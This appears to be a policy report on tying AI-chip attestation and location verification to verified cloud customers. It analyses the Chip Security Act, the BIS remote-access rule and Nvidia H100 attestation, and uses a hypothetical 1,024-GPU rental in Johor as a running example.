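# Linking AI chip attestation and location checks to verified cloud customers

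## What compute reporting has to prove

Compute, or computing power, is what AI developers pay for when they train or run a model. It comes from accelerators, which are chips built for the parallel arithmetic that neural networks need. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best known. Compute reporting means telling a government who used how much compute, on which chips and in which country. Governments have two reasons to want this information. First, the United States has restricted exports of advanced accelerators to China since October 2022, but a company that cannot buy the chips may still be able to rent time on them abroad. Second, the most capable models have generally taken the most compute to train, so a very large training run is an early sign of a model that a safety regulator might want to examine.

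A compute report could draw on two kinds of record, kept by different parties. An accelerator can sign an attestation, which is a cryptographic statement of its identity and the firmware it is running, and the time it takes to answer a signed challenge limits how far it can be from the challenger. A cloud provider keeps a file on each customer that includes its name, owner, contract and bills. Neither record is enough for a regulator on its own, because the attestation doesn't name the customer and the customer file doesn't show that the chips in the contract exist.

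### Renting accelerators

Most AI developers can't afford to build and run their own data centres, so they rent from large cloud companies or from neoclouds, whose main business is renting out AI chips. Each server often holds eight chips, and a provider can give a customer access to a server in more than one way.

In a bare-metal rental, the customer gets a whole physical machine, installs an operating system and controls nearly everything that runs on it. The provider keeps control of the building, power, network and usually a small management processor that can restart or wipe the server. The provider knows which account has each server but little about what happens inside it.

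The provider runs a program called a hypervisor on the server, which gives each customer a virtual machine (a computer imitated in software) with some or all of the server's accelerators attached. Several customers may share one server, and the provider can move chips between accounts quickly. The record of who had which chip at which hour is therefore kept in the provider's control software, where the provider can edit it.

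A firm may lease a few hundred servers from a data centre for a year and rent them out by the week. The data centre's tenant, meaning the customer account to which it has allocated the machines, is then the reseller, and the data centre's records may not include the people who train a model on them.

Very large orders are hard to place unnoticed. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that a purchase worth tens of millions of dollars usually goes through a sales team, and that developers want their chips in one tightly connected cluster. Providers also bill by the chip-hour, so they already know how many chips of each type a customer has rented and for how long.

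### Know your customer

Businesses use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish a customer's legal identity, ownership and purpose. These checks are most developed in banking. US law requires banks to identify their customers, examine risky ones more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. Banks must also identify the beneficial owner of a legal entity, meaning the person or company that ultimately owns or controls it. The US Treasury's definition covers anyone who has substantial control of a company or owns at least 25 per cent of it.

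Egan and Heim suggest that compute providers collect similar information from each customer, including proof of incorporation, a list of directors, and the names, birth dates and nationalities of beneficial owners, and check it all against government registries. The customer would also describe in general terms what the compute is for, and the provider would look into any company to which the customer sublets it. The provider would then watch for changes, such as use that looks like training by a customer who had said it would only run finished models.

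The banking precedent is only partly encouraging. As Egan and Heim recount, regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion. Depositors split their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice called structuring. A developer could do much the same by splitting a training project into pieces or spreading it across several providers.

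### Why regulators depend on self-reports

An outsider can check some of a KYC file against company registries. The stated purpose of the compute is much harder to check, because the customer simply writes it down and the provider has usually promised not to inspect what the customer runs. Some providers also sell confidential computing, hardware isolation that prevents even the machine's operator from seeing a customer's data. The provider does know how many chip-hours a customer used, but the regulator has to rely on the provider's figure.

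Under US rules, such statements now pass along a chain. A rule on remote access from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Under it, BIS expects exporters of advanced chips to obtain information about the foreign data centre's KYC checks, including whether companies or people from China and other arms-embargoed countries own or control any of its customers (National Law Review, 2026). The tenant reports its ownership to the data centre, the data centre tells the chip seller, and the seller keeps the file in case BIS asks, so a false statement by the tenant can pass through every step unchanged.

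Physical inspection helps, but it also has weaknesses. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe the US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro on charges of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers replaced machines that had already gone to China, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald concede that most of the ten verification methods they list rely to some degree on trusting the exporter or the chip owner.

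### A rental in Johor

Suppose a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, rents 1,024 Nvidia H100s (128 servers of eight chips each) to a company registered in Singapore. The company's papers are in order, but they leave its ultimate parent unclear.

The case is invented but fairly ordinary. Sixteen of Malaysia's 27 new data centres are in Johor, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, which relays a Deutsche Welle report. The article also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access to overseas data centres would provide about 24 per cent of China's computing capacity by the end of 2026, with roughly three-quarters of that remote capacity in Southeast Asia. This is a single estimate of a trade that the parties have little reason to publicise.

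US export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is operations per second weighted by the length of the numbers involved. The National Law Review puts an H100 at 15,832 TPP, so the Johor rental comes to about 16.2 million, above the 12 million at which the November rule's control on remote access applies. With the same chips, building and Singapore company, that control applies if the parent company is in Shenzhen but not if it is in Osaka. Even with an Osaka parent, the rule separately requires a licence to send such chips to Malaysia, although Morrison Foerster notes an exception for qualifying recipients with a US headquarters or parent.

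Suppose a data centre sends a regulator a monthly report listing 1,024 H100s, their location in Johor, the company renting them, and the amount of computation done. Each of these four claims needs its own kind of evidence.

- The chips are genuine and in a known state. Each chip could support this with a signed attestation, which a verifier checks against the manufacturer's certificates and a list of known good firmware.
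- The chips are in Johor. Landmark servers, trusted machines at known places, could support this by timing the chips' signed answers.
- The data centre has allocated these chips to this verified customer. Support would come from a binding, a checkable link between the chips' attestations and the customer's account for a stated period, together with a KYC file on the company behind the account.
- The reported usage is true. Usage metering could support this, if the chip or another trusted component recorded the computation in a form that outsiders can check against bills and power draw.

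One claim can be true while another is false. All 1,024 chips might be genuine and in Johor, but the data centre operator might have given them to another tenant. Or the allocation might be correct, but the Singapore company might have sublet half the servers the next day. The evidence also comes from different parties. The chip maker certifies the chips, the operator of the landmark servers vouches for the distance, and only the data centre operator knows the allocation.

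A provider's bills record hours of use, but the regulator wants the number of calculations performed, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Avellar and Grunewald say a provider would calculate this by multiplying the chips' peak speed, the share of that speed in use, the active seconds and the number of accelerators. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, takes the H100's peak as 10^15 FLOP per second. At that speed, 1,024 chips running for 30 days would perform about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than the training compute he lists for PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022.

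No real training job runs at the peak, however. At 40 per cent of peak, the month's total is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and at 20 per cent it is half that. A bill for reserved time would show 737,280 chip-hours in both cases. Where a provider cannot measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald would let it assume a default value or infer one from power consumption. This seems reasonable for spotting very large users but rather weak for settling a dispute about a threshold.

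### The early proposals

Shavit's March 2023 paper proposes a way to verify training runs. Firmware on each chip would, at random moments, save a copy of the model weights held in the chip's memory and log a hash of it, a short fingerprint that matches only that copy. The developer would keep a transcript of the training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights, and inspectors would test whether that run could have produced the logged weights. Governments would also maintain a directory of who owns each chip, so that inspectors could request a random sample and check it for tampering. On his assumptions, which include ten million chips worldwide, about 232 inspectors would be enough to detect a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere within a month of its end, with 90 per cent probability. The hard part was testing the transcript, and Shavit left finding a provably secure way to do so to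 future work.

In his scheme, one party, the "Prover", both owns the chips and trains the model. When chips are rented, the owner and the developer are different parties. For the Johor chips, the ownership directory would correctly list the data centre, but not the Singapore company.

In October of the same year, US cloud providers had no obligation to verify who their customers were before giving them access to advanced AI compute. Egan and Heim proposed requiring KYC above a threshold set at about the training compute of the leading models of the day, with warnings when a customer reached, for instance, 50 and 80 per cent of it. They argued partly that a provider can cut off a rental at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after export. The scheme would also protect customers' privacy, since the provider would count chip-hours without looking at the customer's code or data. But the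 count comes from the provider's own books, and Egan and Heim asked how a regulator would notice a provider that did the checks badly or skipped them. They suggested rewards for whistleblowers and spot checks by a government enforcement team, which might catch a careless provider but are less likely to catch one that carefully falsifies its records.

In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed a hardened security module on every data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required an operating licence, that licence was current. A user could also use the same hardware to prove facts about a workload, such as the amount of computation in a training run, without handing over the data. Many of the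 parts already existed in commercial chips, but according to CNAS these were not generally built to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access, and adequate security would take leading firms between 18 months and four years of work. The plan also needed a way to track who owns the chips.

Later work has mostly treated the hardware and the customer separately. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets the goal of reliable outside checks on how computing resources are "allocated and used", which is close to what the Johor regulator wants. The mechanisms it describes cover the workload, the connections between chips, the location and the licence. The tenant's legal identity would have to come from another source.

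A partial scheme can work as designed and still miss the violation. A location check on the 1,024 H100s would correctly place them in Malaysia while a barred company used them over the internet. A scheme that only screens customers could produce an accurate file on the Singapore company and its parent, but the regulator would still have to rely on the data centre to report which chips the company had, and how many. A proposal to join the records has to make the identifiers match, so that the chip listed against the customer's account is the one that signed the attestation and answered the landmark server.

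Of the works above, Avellar and Grunewald come closest to this. They treat location, user and use as separate checks, but two of their audits would link them. In one, a BIS platform would compare exporters' KYC reports with licences, shipping records and serial counts, and flag any large customer without a report. In the other, cloud providers would link cluster allocation logs and billing records to each customer's identifier and report the FLOP supplied. Both audits compare records with other records, most of which the provider or exporter supplies. In discussing inspections, Avellar and Grunewald note that people can forge serial numbers and that cryptographic attestation of a powered-on chip would be stronger confirmation. If the allocation log used such attestation, it would identify each Johor chip by its signing key, alongside the tenant's name and rental hours.

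## What US rules require of chips and of cloud customers

Judging by the published texts and summaries, no US rule yet requires anyone to record which chips a particular cloud tenant used. Congress and the Commerce Department have dealt with chips and customers separately. The Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to include in the annual defence bill, concerns where exported chips are. The BIS rule that took effect in November concerns who uses them remotely.

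### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025. ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the bill, defines a chip security mechanism as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". The definition has no further limits, so it would have covered almost any security measure, from a cryptographic protocol to a physical lock.

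The duty itself was more specific. Within 180 days of the Act becoming law, Commerce would have had to require location verification on every covered chip before export. The covered chips are the advanced accelerators that US export rules already single out, along with the computers that contain them. A marked-up draft from July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), kept the broad definition but added a list of examples:

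- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the place where the end user has approval to keep the chips;
- periodic certifications by a US-headquartered company or its subsidiary that it can account for all its chips, provided Commerce finds that it keeps continuous and secure control of them;
- "ping-based" location checks, in which a trusted landmark server exchanges messages with secure software or firmware at the chip's end;
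- any other mechanism that Commerce decides can verify location with significant confidence.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's version of March 2026 also gives a list. Rehman (2026) quotes that version at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and reads it as letting Commerce choose among about four options, any one of which would be enough. Rehman disclaims legal experience, but the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) describes the bill similarly, saying the mechanisms could include on-site audits, "legal attestations" or location trackers. A legal attestation here is a company's signed statement, not the cryptographic attestation that a chip produces.

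The bill therefore permits delay-based location checks but does not require them. Commerce could require landmark servers to time the responses of every exported accelerator, or it could accept an auditor's visit with a list of serial numbers. The July draft also specifies that it does not direct Commerce to mandate a hardware location mechanism, a kill switch, or a geofence that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area.

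The bill's March text, which Rehman quotes, requires a mechanism that can reliably verify whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern. This is looser than requiring location verification. The text also limits the duty to techniques that are feasible and appropriate on the day the Act becomes law. Nvidia and other companies had argued that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible, and if Commerce agreed, it could fall back on audits. Some supporters nonetheless describe the bill as if it had settled the matter. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, praises it for "implementing location verification".

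For the Johor data centre, this choice determines what evidence the regulator gets. Landmark servers could query all 1,024 chips every day. An audit would produce a count from one visit, and Rehman objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, giving an operator time to move incriminating equipment. The Super Micro indictment, which alleges the use of dummy servers, suggests that this worry is realistic. Under the July draft, a US cloud company running the data centre could use company certification, but a Malaysian-owned operator could not. Certification would also leave the regulator relying on another self-report.

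### Deadlines, waivers and the final text

The committee voted 42–0 on 26 March 2026 to send its substitute version to the full House, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. Rehman's comparison of the May 2025 and March 2026 texts shows that most of the deadlines doubled.

| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a basic security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
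| Commerce sets up reporting of suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Must do so within two years of the assessment | May do so within two years of the assessment |

If the Act becomes law in December 2026, Commerce would have until December 2027 to require the basic mechanisms. Stronger ones might not become compulsory until about December 2030, if ever. These are outer limits. Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened them and urges Americans to press Commerce to move much faster. Huizenga says the bill benefited from industry feedback and the administration's technical assistance.

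The original bill also required Commerce to examine "workload verification methods", which might have helped check the reported usage in the Johor example. The numbering in the July draft suggests that its drafters struck this item, but they kept a general instruction to study any other method that Commerce considers appropriate.

The July draft also contains a waiver, which deals with foreign competition. Commerce would first issue a foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods that companies make abroad with US technology. If competing foreign chips were still undermining the Act's goals, Commerce could waive any of the Act's requirements after giving Congress seven days' written notice and a quantitative analysis. The March version allows for technical difficulties by requiring verification only "to the maximum extent practicable".

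Whether the waiver survives depends on the final text, which congressional leaders had not released when Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December. Her sources said that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed, had agreed to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. They expected the package within days and said the bill had changed very little, so the March substitute is probably the best guide to what Congress will pass. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

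In its cost estimate, the Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. These staff would finalise regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress. The estimate doesn't list running landmark servers or inspecting foreign data centres among their tasks, presumably because exporters would have to arrange the security mechanisms.

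### The November rule on remote access

The customer duty comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, before the agency had considered public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. According to the agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule.

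The rule adds section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, when the supplier has "knowledge" that they will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million aggregate TPP of compute to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the ratings of all the chips involved, and Country Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The control applies wherever the data centre is.

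Exceeding 12 million TPP takes 758 H100s, or about 95 eight-chip servers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era licensing scheme that BIS never enforced and has formally rescinded, would have let a company export more than twice that amount without a licence, under its provision for low-volume orders.

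TPP measures a chip's speed, not the work it does, so an idle cluster counts the same as a busy one. BIS can therefore apply the threshold without a trustworthy FLOP figure, but it must know the number and type of chips available to the customer and where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. The chip details should be in the rental contract, while the headquarters location may be much harder to find.

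The Export Administration Regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids the facts. A supplier therefore can't protect itself by not asking. BIS expects it to obtain and keep the records of the data centre's KYC checks described above to support any claim that it lacked knowledge. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the National Law Review says the supplier faces a red flag and must resolve it before going ahead. WilmerHale goes further, saying the supplier is then presumed to know of a violation.

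But a supplier that made a reasonable inquiry and believed a tenant's false answer would presumably lack knowledge, and could ship the chips without breaking the rule.

The duty continues after delivery. When a supplier ships without a BIS authorisation, it must warn the recipient that switching the chips to the restricted use later will require one. Such a switch counts as an in-country transfer even if nobody moves the chips. The data centre operator then needs the licence, even if it had no part in importing the hardware. WilmerHale finds no exception for data centres run by US-headquartered companies. Placing the duty on the operator seems sensible, since it knows its tenants better than the chip supplier does. BIS can also tell an individual company that specified shipments need a licence.

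The rule excludes computing that customers use only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content on shopping sites and social media. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. But the exclusion depends on how the chips are used, and a customer could use the same chips to train a language model. Neither a location check nor records of who owns the customer would reveal this.

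### Applying the rule in Johor

Suppose a supplier is about to ship the 1,024 H100s. The planned rental is above the threshold, and the Singapore company's papers don't identify its ultimate parent. The supplier therefore has a red flag and would have to resolve it or apply for a licence.

The chips would probably need a licence anyway, because they are going to Malaysia. The same requirement, with its exception for US recipients, covers Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only preapproved entities. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements, which gives Malaysia a reason to check its data centres' tenants itself.

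If the chips were already running in Johor before the rule appeared, and the parent turns out to be in Shenzhen, the data centre has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue the service. Otherwise it must "face future export restrictions", in the rule's words quoted by Morrison Foerster. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition the operator would break without this licence. BIS also doesn't define the "significant" computing power that brings an existing data centre under the provision, although it appears to mean 12 million TPP.

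The Singapore company's parent in Osaka could also sell it to a Shenzhen firm. Nothing in the building would change, but the data centre would then be providing more than 12 million TPP to a company with a Chinese parent. On Morrison Foerster's reading, the rule requires authorisation for that change of use. The operator would learn of the sale only if the tenant reported it or the operator checked the ownership again.

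Subletting raises a similar problem because the control covers access through intermediaries. If the Singapore company sublet 100 of its 128 servers to a Shenzhen developer, the developer would have about 12.7 million TPP and the control would apply. With 90 servers it would have about 11.4 million, which is below the threshold, but the control could still apply if other companies from the restricted countries also rented capacity there. WilmerHale reads the rule as adding up the access of all such companies at a data centre, so two Chinese-owned tenants with 64 servers each would together exceed the threshold.

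A tenant that wanted to avoid the control might do better to divide the chips between buildings. Two data centres with 512 H100s each would provide about 8.1 million TPP apiece. BIS would add these together only if the sites were "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to assess whether theirs qualify. To verify an operator's assessment, a regulator would need to know how the network connects the sites, which isn't in an ordinary KYC file.

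### The dispute over BIS's authority

For years BIS held that renting out computing power was not an export, because a cloud provider ships no goods, software or technology to the customer. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

The new rule avoids this by attaching the licence to the hardware. There is a reasonable case for this approach, since export law has long restricted what recipients may do with controlled goods. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the earlier position without entirely overturning it. WilmerHale is more doubtful. It argues that BIS appears to be regulating a service that foreign companies provide, and finds it unclear whether the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows every part of the rule.

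BIS will find it harder to persuade a court that the 2018 law already covers remote access through cloud services, because it urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the law to such access. BIS apparently believed it needed the new power. The bill attracted some support from both parties but has not become law. Congress may yet settle the question through the AI Overwatch Act, which has provisions to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres. Eastland reports that this bill is also going into the defence package.

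In October 2023, BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries when they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. It now says this wording already covered chips whose computing power was rented to such an entity. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats this as a retroactive prohibition that will surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments contestable.

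The older restriction has a different test. According to WilmerHale, BIS applies it when a restricted company bought the chips or is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of the data centre's compute. A Shenzhen-owned tenant with 1,024 H100s in the Johor building would meet the test if the building held only H100s and fewer than 2,048 of them. BIS says companies should voluntarily disclose their violations.

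Commerce had earlier proposed, in January 2024, that US cloud providers and foreign resellers of their services verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Both requirements would have applied to companies because they sold cloud services, regardless of what hardware they had bought. The rule was still a proposal when the Biden administration left office in January 2025, and President Trump immediately revoked the 2023 executive order behind the training reports. Even if it had taken effect, the rule would have covered the Johor rental only if the data centre belonged to a US provider or resold a US provider's services.

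### Whether any rule joins the records

The Chip Security Act comes closest to linking chips to their users. The July 2025 draft would let Commerce keep a record of each covered chip's location and current end user, and require licence holders to supply the information. Rehman finds a similar, still optional power in the March 2026 version and argues that Congress should make it compulsory. The Congressional Budget Office adds that companies that make, sell or transfer advanced chips without needing a licence would have to give Commerce information on request, which it expects them to have readily available.

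However, the record may not name a tenant. The July draft places audits at the "end-user's approved destination", which suggests that the end user is the company holding the chips. In Johor, that would be the data centre. But BIS uses the phrase "remote end user" when discussing its 2023 restriction, so Commerce might read "end user" more broadly and include the Singapore company.

The bill's reporting duty also now focuses less on who uses the chip. Originally, a licence holder would have had to tell BIS if it had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or had been diverted to a user not named on the licence application. The March version, as Rehman quotes it, requires a report when the security mechanism fails to confirm that the chip has not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern, including when there is evidence of tampering. A change of tenant in Johor would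 not trigger a report based on a location check, because the chip would not have moved.

Section 744.24 has the opposite weakness, since it apparently doesn't require data centres to identify individual chips. The KYC records cover customers and their owners, and the threshold requires a data centre to add up the capacity it provides to some of them. Neither BIS's summary nor the law firms' accounts describe a duty to list serial numbers or device keys, the secret keys that individual chips use to sign attestations. A data centre could apparently answer a supplier's questions with a customer list and a capacity total.

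The rule's new monthly reports list companies and chips in the same document. A supplier that relies on the exception for US recipients in the five countries must name the parties to each transaction, their ultimate parents and any additional end users. According to the National Law Review, it must also give the product name and stock code, the TPP, the quantity and the date. But a stock code identifies only the chip model, so 1,024 H100s could appear on a single line. The report also covers only a shipment or transfer, and doesn't record who rented the chips afterwards. Because the reports are required under the exception for US companies, a Johor transaction with no US recipient wouldn't produce one.

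A regulator matching the files by hand might have location results for every chip in the building, if Commerce chooses landmark servers, and a KYC file showing that the Singapore company rents 1,024 H100s there. If the building held 4,000 identical H100s, neither file would show which 1,024 were the company's.

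## How a data-centre GPU proves its identity and state

Attestation could give the regulator a reliable identifier for each of the 1,024 H100s in Johor, which serial numbers and stock codes can't provide. Nvidia builds a different secret key into each of its recent data-centre GPUs, so no chip should be able to imitate another's signature.

### The roles in an attestation

Engineers use attestation well beyond AI. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, give the example of a bank's system that refuses to deal with another machine unless it knows that the machine is in a good state. Their document, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 9334, provides a common vocabulary for such checks on any kind of device. Its main roles are:

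- the attester, a device that produces evidence about itself;
- the verifier, which checks the evidence and issues a result;
- the relying party, which uses the result to make a decision;
- the endorser, typically the manufacturer, which vouches for the device's ability to produce sound evidence;
- the reference value provider, also typically the manufacturer, which supplies the known good values that the evidence should match.

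In Nvidia's system, the GPU is the attester. Nvidia is the endorser and the reference value provider, and it runs the default verifier. The IETF architecture allows one organisation to hold several roles. The relying party is usually a tenant who wants to check a rented machine before loading confidential data, but it could be a regulator. A regulator using Nvidia's service would depend on the company for the certificates, reference values and verdict, unless someone else ran the verifier.

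Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes for the evidence, which they compare to passports and background checks. On the passport route, the Johor data centre would send the evidence to a verifier and show the result to the regulator. On the background-check route, the data centre would send the evidence to the regulator, which would forward it to a verifier and get the result back. The second route would let the regulator choose the verifier and keep a copy of the evidence, but the data centre might object if the evidence contained sensitive details of its systems.

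### From the factory to the token

*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), an Nvidia white paper, gives the fullest public account of the procedure. The procedure begins in the factory, where each H100 gets its own pair of cryptographic keys. Only the private key can make signatures, which anyone with the public key can check. Nvidia burns the private key into the chip's fuses, tiny circuits that a manufacturer can set permanently. The company keeps the public key and says it destroys every other copy of the private key, though outsiders cannot verify this. The private key is the device key, which Nvidia calls the identity key.

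Each chip also has a certificate, a signed statement that links its public key to a device made by Nvidia. A verifier can get the certificate from the chip or from an Nvidia service, using an identifier embedded in the chip.

When the GPU starts up, it loads only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and the hardware prevents changes to that firmware until the next reset. At each full reset, the chip also generates a second key, the attestation key, to sign its reports. The chip uses the device key to sign a certificate for the attestation key, and Nvidia's certificate authority certifies the device key, which completes the chain of certificates.

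An attestation starts with a nonce, a random number of at least 128 bits, which is long enough that nobody could prepare signed answers for every possible value in advance. The GPU puts the nonce in a report with hashes of its firmware and configuration, called measurements, and signs the report with the attestation key.

Nvidia's attestation software normally generates the nonce. In Johor, that software would run on the data centre's own servers, so the data centre could present results it had collected earlier. To prevent this, the regulator would do better to send its own nonce and check that the same number comes back.

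In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reports that a GPU still passed attestation after they modified Nvidia's kernel driver, the software through which the operating system controls the GPU. According to a reply, the GPU's measurements cover the firmware stored on the card (the VBIOS), the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the chip, but not the kernel driver. A matching driver version therefore doesn't show that the driver is unaltered. To establish that, a tenant also needs an attestation from the server's CPU.

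The software then sends the signed report, the certificates and the nonce to the verifier. Nvidia's default verifier, the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service, carries out these steps:

1. It checks whether the same chip has already used this nonce.
2. It checks every certificate in the chain, including whether Nvidia has revoked any of them.
3. It checks the signature on the report.
4. It fetches the reference values for that GPU model and driver version, and checks the signature and certificate on those too.
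5. It compares the chip's measurements with the reference values.
6. It issues a signed token containing the result.

The service keeps used nonces in memory for 24 hours. Each server instance has its own memory, so a second instance might accept a nonce that the first would reject. This is another reason for a regulator to track its own nonces.

Nvidia can revoke a chip's certificate, for example after learning that someone has extracted the chip's key. It can also revoke the certificate for a set of reference values. Nertney describes a local verifier for sites without an internet connection, but warns that the verifier's revocation data may be out of date.

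Nvidia publishes the reference values online, in files named after the product and its driver or firmware version. IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* shows how to request a list of these files, so a verifier that Nvidia doesn't run could also obtain them. A match with the reference values shows that the chip is running firmware that Nvidia released, but not that the firmware is free of security flaws. The regulator would have to rely on Nvidia for that too.

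The token has an expiry time, and the temporary certificate behind its signature lasts 24 hours. The relying party checks the signature and then applies its own policy. For instance, Nvidia's token can contain a warning that a certificate is on hold. A tenant in a hurry might accept the token despite the warning, while a regulator might count the chip as unverified until Nvidia resolves the problem.

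### What the token records

The verifier returns an overall token with the general result, plus a separate token for each device. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists every field, and the main ones in the current version are these:

| Field or group of fields | What it records |
|---|---|
| Overall result | Whether the attestation succeeded |
| Nonce | The random number used, and whether the chip's report contains it |
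| Universal entity ID | An identifier for the GPU |
| Hardware model and manufacturer ID | The model of GPU and the maker of its firmware |
| Certificate status | Expiry date, validity and any reason for revocation, for the chip's report and the reference values |
| Signature checks | Whether the signatures on the report and the reference values are valid |
| Driver and VBIOS versions | The version numbers in use |
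| Measurement result | Whether the measurements match the reference values |
| Secure boot and debug status | Whether each is enabled |
| Switch connections (optional) | Identifiers for the GPU's connections to NVSwitches, the chips that link GPUs within a server |

None of the token's fields gives the chip's location, the customer using it or the amount of computation it has done. The token supports only the first of the four claims in the Johor data centre's monthly report, that the chips are genuine and in a known state. An H100 that had been idle for a month could produce the same attestation results as one that had spent the month training a model.

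The chip identifier is still useful for counting chips. Suppose the Johor building held only 900 of the 1,024 H100s. The operator couldn't hide the shortfall by having 124 of them respond twice, because their identifiers would appear twice. A regulator with tokens from two data centres would also notice if both claimed the same chips. But the operator could have 124 genuine H100s in another country respond over the network, and their tokens would look no different from the rest.

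Cloud providers can add information that the GPU doesn't have. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* describes a token that contains the customer's project ID and the virtual machine's zone, along with a section on the GPU. The project ID and zone come from Google's systems, however, and a project ID is not a verified legal identity.

A token also describes the chip at only one moment. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, before a confidential workload receives any secrets. This suits a tenant about to load a model, but a regulator checking a month-long rental would have to repeat the challenge, at least after every reset and preferably at times the operator couldn't predict.

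### Attestation with and without confidential computing

Nvidia developed these features largely for confidential computing. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, extended confidential computing from CPUs to GPUs. In confidential mode, the tenant's virtual machine runs in memory that the hypervisor can't read, and the GPU encrypts the data it exchanges with that machine. The CPU must also support this mode. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV as the required features.

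Attestation no longer requires this mode. The prerequisites in an earlier version of Nvidia's software documentation covered only a GPU attached to a confidential virtual machine. The newer version has a separate entry for "general GPU attestation" outside confidential computing, which needs only a supported GPU and a way to collect the evidence. The Johor tenant could therefore keep its bare-metal servers in their normal mode. It would still have to cooperate, because it controls the operating system on which the collection software runs and could refuse to run that software, although it couldn't forge the chip's signature.

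A failed attestation doesn't necessarily stop a chip from working. In confidential mode, the user or the provider's control software has to mark the GPU as ready before it accepts work, and according to Nvidia's documentation, this does not happen automatically after attestation. Outside confidential mode, this step isn't required. The security module that CNAS proposed would instead stop the chip itself.

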